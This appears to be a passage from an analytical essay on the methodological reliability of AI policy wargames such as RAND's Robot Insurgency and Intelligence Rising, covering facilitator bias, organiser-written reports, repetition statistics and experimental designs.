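The nationalisation row in the table depends on rulings as well as written rules. The US team's extra check can represent opposition in Congress or the company's legal challenges, played as a contest of soft power. Suppose, for illustration, that each check succeeds 60% of the time, and that the Chinese team must pass one check and the US team two. Nationalisation will then succeed 60% of the time in China and 36% of the time in the United States (0.6 × 0.6). After enough games, the facilitators will notice that it works better in China, but the difference comes from the second check, which reflects an assumption about Congress and the courts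 that may be correct but that they put into the game themselves.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report small differences in how facilitators resolved nationalisation and decided how safe an advanced AI system was. The safety rulings matter because they can determine whether the game ends in catastrophe. The three facilitators regularly shared lessons from their games, which probably made their rulings more consistent but also means that their agreement should not be counted as three independent opinions.

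*Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011), a talk by a professor at the US Naval War College, explains why new subjects make this problem worse. In a game about a conventional battle, physics and the records of past fights limit what can happen, and the adjudicator chooses among known possibilities or rolls dice. Nobody has such records for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The adjudicators must decide what could happen, then what did happen and what to tell each team, although they know no more than the players about how such a conflict would work. A later article, *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), argues that these adjudicators are "dominant players" and that it is a mistake to treat them as "impartial controllers". An AGI crisis is at least as unfamiliar as the conflicts Downes-Martin had in mind.

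Goldblum and Reddie make the same objection to white cells, the groups that decide outcomes in a game. If the game's designers sit in the white cell, they can manipulate the results, and in the worst case steer them towards a conclusion that a sponsor chose in advance. Goldblum and Reddie would prefer to solve this with controlled experiments. Weuve, Perla and colleagues had already warned in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a guide to how military wargames fail, that letting participants act in more than one role can cause problems.

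The most detailed treatment comes from a working group of 17 experienced wargamers. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) defines a "malign" game as one that looks valid but leads decision-makers into bad choices. Half the group listed ways to build one deliberately, including putting advocates of an idea on the adjudication team, designing adjudication to favour certain outcomes, and making the objectives so general that nobody notices the bias. The group thought that even deliberate deception can come from people who are sure they are right.

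In a short paper for the group, John Lillard blamed malign games on sponsors who don't provide enough time, expertise or attention. Lillard argued that players who aren't immersed in a game won't act as they would in reality. RAND's two-hour format suits busy officials but gives them little time to become immersed. Another member, Peter Perla, warned that when the same result keeps appearing, analysts must find out why before treating it as an insight, because it may come from the game itself. But Perla also thought it matters most whether an insight proves correct in the real world, however people arrived at it. By that standard, the lesson about attribution is probably a good one, even though RAND didn't need four runs to discover it.

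Sponsors can also interfere with an exercise. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls a major wargame in which a senior leader and a sponsor's representative overrode the game's director and changed the design during play. As a result, the sponsor lost information it needed, and analysts could no longer compare play before and after the change. RAND's AI exercises are less exposed to such pressure, because RAND initiated the research and says that its donors have no influence over the findings. But when one team sponsors, designs and facilitates an exercise, no outside client can object to a bad design.

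These criticisms draw mainly on long experience and analogies with psychological research. They show convincingly how a facilitator could shape the outcome, but they do not measure how much the outcome would have changed with a different facilitator.

### Do players tell organisers what they want to hear?

Even without a biased ruling, players may guess what the organisers hope to find and act accordingly. Researchers call this a *demand effect*, and the best measurements suggest that it is small in surveys. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected. Telling them did not change the results. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

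*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), by the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth, tested how much people change their choices to please researchers. In 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with another person, the researchers told some participants that they expected high choices and others that they expected low ones. If people try to please researchers, the true answer should lie between the two groups' averages. The gap between those averages was typically small, at a mean of 0.13 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much people's choices vary. If donations had a standard deviation of $20, for example, the gap would be $2.60. The gap was considerably larger when participants were told that choosing more, or choosing less, would do the researchers a favour.

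These results are reassuring about people's tendency to act on a guess, but less so about a live exercise. Someone who answers an online survey is anonymous, may not be paying much attention, and will never meet the researcher. A player in a live exercise may have come because a friend of the organisers suggested it, and spends hours with a facilitator who can show interest in one remark and move on from another. The other players also hear the facilitator's reactions, so a hint that sways one person can redirect the whole group.

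The studies also measure different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the researchers' aim changed the difference between experimental groups. That difference stays the same if a wish to please raises everyone's answers by the same amount. The AI series mostly report what players said or did, without a comparison group, so any such shift would remain in their results. De Quidt and colleagues' study is more relevant because it measured changes in the answers themselves, but its participants were not facing a facilitator either.

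Some features of the exercises counteract demand effects. Teams in Intelligence Rising want to win, and senior officials are used to disagreeing with whoever is chairing a meeting, so demand effects are probably weakest for competitive moves and strongest for requests for capabilities. RAND's notetakers record the capabilities players wish for, even when the discussion only implies them. Players who realise this can easily name a few more to be helpful. The RAND report's list of seven capabilities is a good source of ideas, but its length doesn't show how unprepared the government is.

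### Separating the jobs

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the designer to run the exercise. Wargaming guidance on opanalytics.ca recommends that the director of a study leave the facilitation to someone else, partly because the director may feel compelled to join the discussion. The same reasoning applies to designers. They could still attend and answer factual questions, as long as a notetaker records what they say. Finding a separate facilitator would be harder for Intelligence Rising than for RAND, because Intelligence Rising's facilitators need to know enough about AI, business and international relations to make rulings on the spot. Existing facilitators have also recruited new ones through their professional networks, so a newcomer may well share the designers' assumptions.

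Changing the facilitator does not remove a result that is built into the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, for example, participants would have demanded attribution under any competent chair. Outsiders need to examine the design before the first run to catch such problems. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent review board that can reject the design's assumptions. One member of the group, Merle Robinson, estimated that the group's suggestions would add about 20% to the time and cost of developing a game. Designers could also write down beforehand which lessons they expect any group to produce, which would take much less time and money. They could then report those lessons as premises and give more space to lessons that were not on the list.

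Organisers can also fix the rules of adjudication in advance. Downes-Martin and colleagues want written rules approved by the sponsor. Rules could not cover every free-form action in Intelligence Rising, but nationalisation, treaty defection and AI safety come up often enough for the designers to decide which dice rolls they require. This would make games easier to compare, but would not make the underlying assumptions correct. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, staff at the US Naval War College similarly reject the idea that more technology, such as computerised adjudication, necessarily makes a wargame more rigorous.

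Rotating facilitators would show how much their discretion matters, especially if organisers assign them to groups at random. For example, if US nationalisation succeeded in 12 of 15 games under one facilitator and in 5 of 15 under another, differences in their rulings would be a likely cause. If the rates were similar, individual quirks would be less of a concern, but assumptions that all the facilitators share could still skew the results.

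Finally, facilitators can log each ruling, noting what the team attempted, which outcomes the facilitators considered, what they decided and why. Downes-Martin would also have analysts study adjudicators as if they were players. In a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College, analysts recorded what each team meant its actions to signal and how its opponent interpreted them. Downes-Martin argues that they could easily have collected the same information from the adjudicators. In Intelligence Rising, even a basic log would let readers count how many US attempts at nationalisation failed only because of the extra roll for Congress.

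## What happens when the organisers also write the report?

Most people who use the lessons of an exercise were not in the room, so they rely on a written account. In both AI series, the organisers write that account. The three designers who led the Intelligence Rising games wrote the paper about them with Alexander Saeri, and the team that designed RAND's exercises writes the after-action reports. Honest organisers can still remember some games better than others, or notice most readily what they expected to see.

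### From 43 games to a list of lessons

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising miss some things even during the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found online games harder to follow because players talked in several video chats at once and sent each other private messages. Their appendix lists only one facilitator for 33 of the 43 games, so for most games no colleague could later correct that person's observations.

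The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. They recorded who played, any changes to the format, and how the game unfolded from start to finish. They also ranked how prominent eleven themes had been, including espionage, military threats and agreements between states or companies. Writing this down soon after a game guards against forgetting, and also against hindsight, because the facilitator doesn't yet know which patterns the paper will report. But the list of themes may draw attention away from anything unexpected.

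A bigger problem is that facilitators completed the form for only 17 games (40%). They also wrote a client report for about a quarter of the games. Even if the two sets don't overlap, about 15 games have neither document. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say which games those are. If facilitators were keener to write up a game that ended in war than one that ended inconclusively, the written record overstates how often games end in war. For the undocumented games, facilitators had to rely on memories up to almost four years old.

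Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a "refresher document" containing only the forms from that person's own games. This kept the facilitators from absorbing a colleague's version of events just before the next step. The three were still not fully independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years. The documents may also have tilted the results towards the 17 games with forms, because they refreshed the facilitators' memories of those games but not of the other 26.

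Each facilitator then listed answers to the study's questions separately. This is probably the best safeguard in the procedure, because in an open discussion the first or most senior person to speak can influence what everyone else says. If all three independently wrote that the runner-up tends to attack the leader, that would be stronger evidence than if one said it and the other two agreed. But the paper does not show who listed what, so readers cannot tell whether all three facilitators listed a pattern or only one did.

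Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three facilitators put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them, named the groups and added observations as they talked. This allowed them to merge duplicates and challenge each other's odd memories, but it also put them under some pressure to agree. A facilitator who had rarely seen a pattern might defer to two who remembered it well, and a group can conclude that something happened "often" after one person tells a vivid story from one game and another recalls something similar. The paper does not distinguish observations that first came up in this discussion from those that facilitators had listed alone.

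In the executive summary of their preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that an "independent party" turned the games into lessons. This was Saeri, whose independence from the games helped because Saeri had no rulings or favourite stories to defend. But Saeri also co-authored the paper and contributed to its analysis and editing, so no one independent of the paper helped draw the lessons.

### What the facilitators were asked to reflect on

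The data in this study are the facilitators' reflections. Nobody coded records of play blind, and the study did not use the players' accounts. The team is studying the game's influence on players separately, with surveys and interviews.

Only one of the study's three questions is about what recurred in play. Another is about which insights into the next ten years of AI "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers", which facilitators could answer without thinking of any particular game. The five insights that came from this question depend on play to very different degrees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite other research for the first two, that AI poses a wide range of risks and that it can destabilise society before it becomes radically transformative, and describe nothing that players did. The third, that few actors have the power to steer AI, rests mainly on the real market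 for researchers and chips. Only the insights about slow governments and the difficulty of cooperation draw heavily on the games.

The remaining question is how the facilitators' own views changed. They report that their concerns about an AI race, and especially about a war it might provoke, "have grown significantly". This is useful to know, but it is evidence about three people who designed a game around a race and then watched it played many times. ChatGPT was also released during those four years, so their views might have shifted the same way without the game.

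### How much support does play give to preparing for nationalisation?

The paper ends with recommendations, which go further than any pattern in the games. One is that governments should explore the nationalisation of AI companies early, so that they do not have to improvise it later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that it may be prudent to set up options now, with safeguards, that leaders could use at very short notice. The argument has several parts, and play supports only some of them:

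| Part of the argument | Where its support comes from |
|---|---|
| Governments often try to nationalise AI companies, or form partnerships with them, near the end of a game | Play |
| Nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China | Facilitators' rulings, based on their knowledge of both countries |
| Nationalisation backed by international agreements gives the best chance of a good outcome | Play, in a small number of games |
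| The United States may need the Defense Production Act or a new law | Knowledge of US law |
| Governments should prepare the option now | The authors' judgement |

Even the findings that come from play are hard to interpret. The paper reports that states competed directly in "a large minority of games", and that this often required nationalisation. But according to a footnote, "nationalisation" includes public-private partnerships, so readers cannot tell how often a government took full control of a company. The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, very rarely came up in US partnerships with AI companies, so the games provide little evidence about how well it would work.

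Some of the play also supports the opposite conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that large gaps in cyber power are destabilising, so a government ready to nationalise quickly might make a race more dangerous.

Players often turned to nationalisation late and in a hurry, which is a good reason to think about it in advance but a much weaker reason to create a standing power to do it. The case for such a power depends on how well a government would run an AI company and how investors would react to the threat of nationalisation, and a few turns of a game cannot test either. The paper's advice that rivals should coordinate on safety is closer to what happened in play, because good outcomes almost always required coordination.

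### From RAND's notes to its findings

Smith and colleagues had an advantage over the Intelligence Rising team because their facilitator had notetakers and did not have to remember a meeting while chairing it. The analysts who had watched the runs used the notes to pick out the "key issues", the judgements they thought the players' decisions had depended on most.

There is a good reason to give this job to people who were present: they may remember whether a remark changed the direction of the meeting or was ignored, which is hard to tell from notes. But they can also remember best the remarks they found interesting. Smith and colleagues do not report how many analysts chose the issues, whether they worked separately at first, or how often they disagreed. The Intelligence Rising procedure is stricter on this point and better described.

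The notetakers also recorded needs that players only implied, which leaves room for interpretation. For example, players said that understanding the rogue AI would be important for a successful response. The analysts took this to imply that the US government needs a way to assess AI models quickly. Players also thought that capturing and studying versions of the AI would be valuable, and the analysts inferred that the government needs the cyber capability to do so quickly. Both inferences are sensible, but the report introduces the whole list as capabilities that the players' judgements "led them to suggest". A reader could easily think that a group of officials had asked for each item.

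Smith and colleagues often state whether a point came up in all four runs, in two or in only one. Readers can therefore tell a widespread concern from a single good idea, which they usually cannot do with the Intelligence Rising paper. They still cannot tell how many players in a run agreed. Girven describes the discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation in RAND's runs as a "growing empirical base", but readers of the Robot Insurgency report see only what the analysts took from it.

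Two RAND colleagues, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder, reviewed the report. Reviewers can catch a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence in a draft, but they would not know that the draft omits an important remark unless they had also read the notes or attended the runs. The report does not say whether Decker and Yoder did either. The same limit applies to reviewers for an academic journal such as *Futures*, which published the Intelligence Rising paper.

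### Who paid for the work

Both teams disclose their funding. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising received a fixed rate for games with paying clients, but often led games for free. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future, initially funded the research, and a donation from Ramana Kumar paid for later work. In 2024, the individual contributors transferred the game's materials and intellectual property to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a UK charity set up to manage the game.

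RAND funded Robot Insurgency from its operating income and gifts. It names eight philanthropic sources, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Several of the eight also fund other work on AI risk.

Nothing in these disclosures suggests that anyone paid for a particular finding, and a facilitator on a fixed fee earns the same whatever they later write. Funding probably affects which exercises are run more than what their reports conclude. Donors who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to fund a scenario about that risk than one in which AI progress stalls and governments have overreacted.

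### How large are such effects in other fields?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the lessons of AI exercises change when the organisers write them. Psychotherapy researchers have measured something similar, the effect of *researcher allegiance*, which is a researcher's belief that one treatment is better than others. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 analysis by Lester Luborsky and colleagues in which allegiance explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. If that figure were typical, knowing who ran a trial would help more in predicting its outcome than knowing which treatments it compared.

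Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between allegiance and results. Allegiance therefore explains only about 7% of the variance in results (0.26 squared), but a correlation of that size can still change many conclusions. Suppose two therapies each win half of all trials, and supporters of each run half of the trials. With a correlation of 0.26, each therapy would win about 63% of the trials run by its own supporters and 37% of those run by its rival's supporters.

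The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) cites a finding by Munder and colleagues that meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find evidence of it.

A correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its trial results does not prove bias, since researchers may prefer a therapy because it really is better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments* (2012), tested this explanation in an analysis where the explanation predicted no link between allegiance and results. They found a substantial link and concluded that allegiance should count as a cause of the differences in results. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways bias could arise, including poorly trained therapists and negative results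 that researchers never publish.

Education research has a similar "developer effect". In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of research on school programmes. Evaluations that developers carried out or commissioned had substantially larger average effects than independent ones, and differences in the programmes' effectiveness did not fully explain the gap. Rebecca Wolf's possible explanations, reported in the education magazine Kappan, include that developers may not publish unfavourable results and that researchers may write their own tests of success or exclude students who are unlikely to benefit. Writing their own tests is similar to exercise organisers deciding after play what counts as an insight.

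Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan reported in 2005 that crime prevention programmes appeared to reduce reoffending more when the evaluators had helped to design them. The criminologist Manuel Eisner later set out two explanations for such gaps. The "cynical view" is that developers' interests bias their studies. The "high fidelity" view is that developers make sure staff deliver the programme properly, so it really does work better in their trials. If the high fidelity view is right, an independent trial with careless staff would underestimate what the programme can do.

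The high fidelity view partly applies to games too, because people who designed a game may run it better, with livelier debate and more convincing events. But running a game well does not make the report's conclusions about China or nationalisation any more accurate. In a therapy trial, by contrast, good delivery helps the patients, so the larger effect is real, at least for them.

The 0.26 figure is not a reliable discount for an AI exercise, because trials have comparison groups and usually fix their outcome measures in advance. The AI series have neither, which gives their organisers more freedom to interpret the results. But most lessons from the exercises don't evaluate something the organisers invented. The closest parallel is the claim by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that playing their game "often proves more effective than abstract discussions" at conveying how large and fast AI-driven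 change could be. They acknowledge that this is an impression from talking to players. The evidence from other fields is most relevant to claims of this kind, and much less relevant to RAND's point about backup communications, which an engineer can check.

### Why organisers might still be the right authors

A team in Intelligence Rising may sign a treaty to limit AI research and then secretly continue the research. The facilitator knows about both, but an observer at another team's table sees only a cooperative partner. The finding that deception is common therefore depends on someone who can see what the facilitator sees. Organisers also know which rules they changed and which odd results came from misunderstandings. An outside author without this knowledge would make different mistakes, but not necessarily fewer.

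Organisers can also disclose their position, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues do. They report their overlapping roles and the three facilitators' similar age, gender and academic affiliation, and they ask readers to keep such limitations in mind. Disclosure may help the organisers as well as their readers. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis, describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not as an attempt to skew results, and cites research suggesting that awareness of the problem may reduce its effects.

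But readers cannot tell from an admission of bias how large the bias is or which conclusions it affects. If they discount everything equally, they will put too little trust in a simple observation, such as that Chinese government and company players sat at the same table, and probably too much in the advice on nationalisation. Authors could help by marking each lesson as something players did, an inference from it, or their own view.

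Psychotherapy researchers also use allegiance-controlled trials, in which each therapy's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the comparison. RAND could adapt this by giving the same notes to an analyst who doubts that AGI is near, asking for a separate list of key issues, and publishing that list alongside its own.

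## Does repeating the exercise make its lessons more reliable?

Chance can skew a single run. One talkative player may dominate the meeting, or an unlucky dice roll may wreck a promising treaty. Repeating the exercise with other people averages out such accidents, so a pattern seen across 43 games is less likely to be a fluke than one seen across four. But repetition doesn't correct for an influence that pushes every run the same way, such as a scenario that always hides the attacker or a recruitment network full of people who worry about AI.

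### What more runs average out

Suppose organisers use the share of runs in which players did something to estimate how often real officials would do it. If the runs are independent, the average squared error of that estimate is

mean squared error = bias² + variance/*n*,

where *n* is the number of runs. Bias is the gap between the true rate and the rate that the exercise would settle on after endless repetition. Variance measures how much single runs differ by chance. For something that either happens or doesn't, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate in the exercise. More runs shrink only the variance term.

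Suppose real officials would retaliate in 50% of crises like the one in the scenario, but the scenario, the choice of players and the facilitator together raise the rate in the exercise to 70%. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance of a single run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Four runs give a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.21/4, or about 0.093. Its square root, the typical error, is about 30 percentage points. With 43 runs the typical error falls to about 21 points, and more runs cannot reduce it below the 20-point bias.

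The longer series would also look much more convincing. Its result would usually fall between 56% and 84%, a range that excludes the right answer of 50%. With only four runs, chance could shift the result so much that a sensible reader would not rule out 50%. In this example, bias causes more error than chance from the sixth run onwards. After that, organisers would probably learn more by changing who plays or who facilitates than by repeating the same kind of game.

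### When something happens in every run

Several of the Robot Insurgency findings appeared in all four runs. In each run, for example, players feared further attacks, and Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about such attacks would have swayed the players towards more aggressive responses. This agreement is weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems.

If an event happens in a fraction *p* of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in all *n* independent runs is *pⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate. If the true rate were lower than this, the chance of seeing the event in every run would be less than 5%.

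| Series | Runs | Lower bound if it happened in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 93% |

A concern that came up in all four runs might therefore come up in slightly less than half of all runs if the exercise were repeated many more times. Even that bound assumes that the organisers chose the concern before they looked at the notes. If they searched the notes for whatever recurred, some topics would appear in all four runs by luck: of 20 unrelated topics that each come up in half of all runs, typically one or two. The Robot Insurgency report lists a similar number of items (19 issues, capabilities and playbooks).

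A view held by a small minority can also easily turn up in every run if a run counts whenever anyone raises it. Smith and colleagues write that in all four runs "at least some participants" thought AI-enabled attacks would call for AI-enabled defences. If each player independently has a 20% chance of raising a point, a group of 12 will raise it 93% of the time, and four such groups will all raise it 75% of the time. A recommendation is less likely to recur in every run if the whole group has to accept it.

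For Intelligence Rising, the executive summary of the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues describes theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) as one of the most common things "seen in all games". This could mean that a theft took place in each of the 43 games, or just that theft was common across the series. If it took place in each game, the bound is 93%. But the facilitators filled in forms for only 17 games. Even if every form records a theft, the forms support a bound of only 84%, and the evidence for the other 26 games depends on memory.

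### Why 119 players are not 119 observations

The ten Viral Uplift runs had 119 participants, or about 12 per run. Their views provide less information than those of 119 people asked separately, because players in the same run could influence one another. For example, if a respected former official called for better disease surveillance in the first ten minutes, several others may have agreed who would never have mentioned it themselves.

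A standard formula estimates how much less. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is now the total number of observations, *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between members of the same group. When *ρ* is 0, people in the same run are no more alike than people in different runs. When it is 1, everyone in a run gives the same answer, and each run counts once.

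For Viral Uplift, *n* is 119 and *m* is 11.9. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 119 players provide about as much information as 28 independent people (119/4.27).

The same formula applies to games grouped by facilitator, because a facilitator's rulings can make their games resemble each other. If the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were divided evenly among three facilitators, each would have led about 14. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 43 games provide about as much information as 43/3.67, or about 12, independent games. This is an approximation, because the facilitators led some games together.

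| Assumed *ρ* | Viral Uplift: 119 players in 10 runs | Intelligence Rising: 43 games, 3 facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 |

All these values of *ρ*, including the 0.3 and the 0.2, are illustrative assumptions. RAND could estimate *ρ* for its own exercises by asking players to write down their preferred response privately before and after the discussion, then comparing how much the responses vary within groups and between groups. A joint recommendation to the President needs no such estimate because each group gives one answer, so ten runs provide at most ten observations.

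If 43 games provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, the correction lowers the bound on how often a pattern seen in every game would occur from roughly 93% to 78%.

Even so, the formula measures only differences between groups. If all three facilitators of Intelligence Rising bias their games in the same direction, one facilitator's games will look no more alike than games led by different people. The estimate of *ρ* could then be close to zero even if the bias is large.

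A programme's total number of runs is even weaker evidence of how reliable any one lesson is. The 52 runs that Girven counted in October 2025 covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. The "hundreds" of simulations mentioned on RAND's web page show how much experience the team has, but a finding about rogue AI agents still depends on the runs that included them.

### Changing the exercise between runs

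This arithmetic assumes that each run repeats the same exercise. But Smith and colleagues explain in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, to "sharpen the discussion" in light of earlier ones. This is good practice for running a useful meeting, because if a briefing confuses the first group, it can be fixed before the next three groups see it.

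But these changes can make the runs look more consistent than they were. Suppose the first group asks whether the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines, and the organisers add targeted shutdowns to the second group's options. If the second group discusses them, that is partly because the first group raised the idea. The report doesn't say what RAND changed, so readers cannot tell whether this happened with any of the findings from all four runs. In the worst case, a finding depends on a detail that differed each time, so each version of the exercise has had only one run, for which the lower bound is 5%.

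Changing the briefing between runs can also strengthen a finding. If players call for the same thing under four noticeably different briefings, their request does not depend on the wording of any one briefing. This argument holds only if organisers publish the changes and the changes do not all push players towards the same topic.

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a larger change to Intelligence Rising, adding a "policy tree" based on recent research into governing advanced AI. They left games with the tree out of the paper, which keeps its 43 games more comparable but omits evidence that may be useful. In the games without the tree, government players struggled to think of inventive regulations. If players did much better with it, that would suggest the earlier difficulty had more to do with how much two or three people can invent in an afternoon than with how governments behave.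 The comparison would be imperfect, since later players also knew more about AI, but it would be more informative than another ten games under the old rules.

The 43 games also differed from one another. The team made small changes to the rules and materials, and the paper pools online and in-person games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that in-person players were often more engaged and came up with more creative actions, but judged that this did not directly affect how the stories unfolded. They may be right, but greater creativity could plausibly affect how inventive government policy was, which is one of the patterns they report.

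An unchanged script can become a different exercise over time, because RAND sets its scenarios in a near future that otherwise resembles the present. In a series that lasts a year or longer, later players will have seen AI systems and political events that earlier players had not. Such changes hardly matter for Robot Insurgency, whose four runs took place within two months.

Organisers can manage the trade-off by treating the first few runs as pilots. They can change the exercise freely during the pilots, then freeze it and count only the runs that follow. If they later need another change, they can start a new numbered version and report its results separately. RAND will need something like this if it goes ahead with its plan to give players ready-made playbooks to criticise. Those runs could improve the playbooks, but their results could not be combined with those from runs in which players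 had to ask for a playbook.

### Repetition by one team, replication by another

Goldblum and Reddie say an experimental wargame should be *repeatable*, so that its designers can run it many times and average out chance, and *reproducible*, so that a different team can run it and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Their group published the manual for its nuclear game SIGNAL and explained the design decisions so that others could copy or alter the game.

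Replication by another team helps because that team brings its own habits and contacts. Suppose that an outcome's true rate is 50%, and that each team's habits typically push its result 15 percentage points up or down, independently of the other teams. One team that runs 40 games will typically be off by about 17 points, almost all of it due to its own habits. Four teams that run ten games each, for the same total of 40, will typically be off by about 11 points, because their habits partly cancel out.

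Repeating an exercise helps less if the teams share a bias. A second team that borrows RAND's Robot Insurgency script will find, for the same reason RAND did, that players want to know who the attacker is. The team could still learn whether a different facilitator or guest list changes which issues come up. To test whether a result is built into the script, it would have to write its own scenario about the same question, but any disagreement would then be harder to explain.

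No outside team appears to have published its own runs of Robot Insurgency or Intelligence Rising. The closest are the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. These used RAND's method with new partners and players, but they are better described as a new exercise in the same family because they used a different crisis, in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model. The Intelligence Rising team has been adding facilitators since 2023 and hopes to publish lessons from them. Games run by the new facilitators would show how much the lessons depend on the original three people, but couldn't separate out the effect of the game itself.

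### When do new runs stop adding new issues?

Much of RAND's work uses exercises to collect issues, capabilities and playbooks. Such an exercise needs to bring up an issue like backup communications at least once, but it doesn't need to establish what percentage of groups would raise it. Qualitative researchers use a standard called *saturation* for this kind of task. They keep collecting data until new interviews or sessions stop producing new themes.

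The chance of finding an issue at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of runs in which it would come up. For an issue that arises in one run in five, the chance is 59% with four runs and 89% with ten. For an issue that arises in one run in ten, it is 34% and 65%. Rare issues can be important. The need for trusted communications, for example, came up in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs. If RAND had held only the other three, its list might not include it. When an issue turns up in only one of four runs, there are probably others still to find, and Smith and colleagues say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive.

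Organisers can show how close a series is to saturation by reporting how many new issues each run added. A sequence such as 12, 5, 2, 0, 0 would suggest that more runs of the same kind would add little, whereas 12, 7, 6, 5 would be a reason to continue. RAND could count new issues from notes it already has, provided its analysts define an issue the same way throughout. If they merge every new remark into an existing category, the series will appear saturated too soon.

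A series can also stop producing new issues because its players have no more to raise. A dozen more groups of AI policy analysts might add none, while one group of hospital managers or power-station engineers might add several. The format also affects which issues come up. In two runs of Robot Insurgency that included backcasting from the crisis, players discussed the security and civil rights problems of products with built-in off switches. Runs without that step might never have reached the subject.

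Changing the exercise between runs often helps organisers find new issues. Once new issues become rare, organisers should vary the players or the format before concluding that their list is complete. To measure how often something happens, however, they need to keep everything fixed. A series that mixes the two approaches can produce a good list of issues, but its counts will be hard to interpret.

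### RAND's analysis of 26 games

In October 2025, Smith and colleagues said that RAND would look for trends once it had run an individual scenario enough times, so that it could judge which policies were best. They also planned to combine results from different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger analysis that drew on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", with players from government, business and civil society.

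This is more than six times as many runs as Robot Insurgency had, with a broader mix of players. Its main takeaway is that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets can cope, and players warned about rapid displacement in "nearly every game". If that meant 24 of the 26 games, for example, and the games were independent, the lower bound would be about 78%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

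The design of the exercise is a much likelier explanation for the agreement between groups. RAND describes these as games in which advanced AI causes "profound economic disruption", so most groups would probably talk about lost jobs, and it is no more surprising if they do so in 26 runs than in four. We would learn more from what players thought would fail first and which remedies they rejected. Pooling two scenarios helps most with findings that aren't already part of either scenario, so separate counts for each are more useful than the total.

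Shenk, Girven and colleagues also include recommendations, which the Robot Insurgency report does not. These are measures that participants believed necessary, whereas RAND had planned to judge which policies were best. If players in all 26 games favoured the same measure, that would show how widely it appeals to people like them. Further runs would not show whether the measure would work, because that depends on labour markets and public budgets.

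## Can controlled experiments separate the players' choices from the organisers' influence?

Repeating an exercise does not remove the organisers' influence, but an *experimental wargame* can remove some of it. Organisers write one scenario, script the facilitator, and prepare two versions that differ in a single respect, such as whether players know who attacked them. They then assign groups to the versions at random and compare their decisions. The groups that play the same version form an *arm* of the experiment. Random assignment stops organisers from giving officials one version and students the other, which would make it impossible to tell whether the version or the players caused a difference in their decisions.

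### What cancels out

Suppose a facilitator who likes decisive action makes every group 20 percentage points more likely to recommend shutting down infected data centres. Groups in both arms get the same push, so it disappears when organisers subtract one arm's rate from the other's. In symbols,

observed difference = true effect + (*b*₁ − *b*₀),

where *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the organisers' influence in the two arms. Here both are 20 points, so the term in brackets is zero. But if the facilitator knows the hypothesis and pushes by 25 points in one arm and 15 in the other, 10 points of the observed difference come from the facilitator. The script is there to prevent this.

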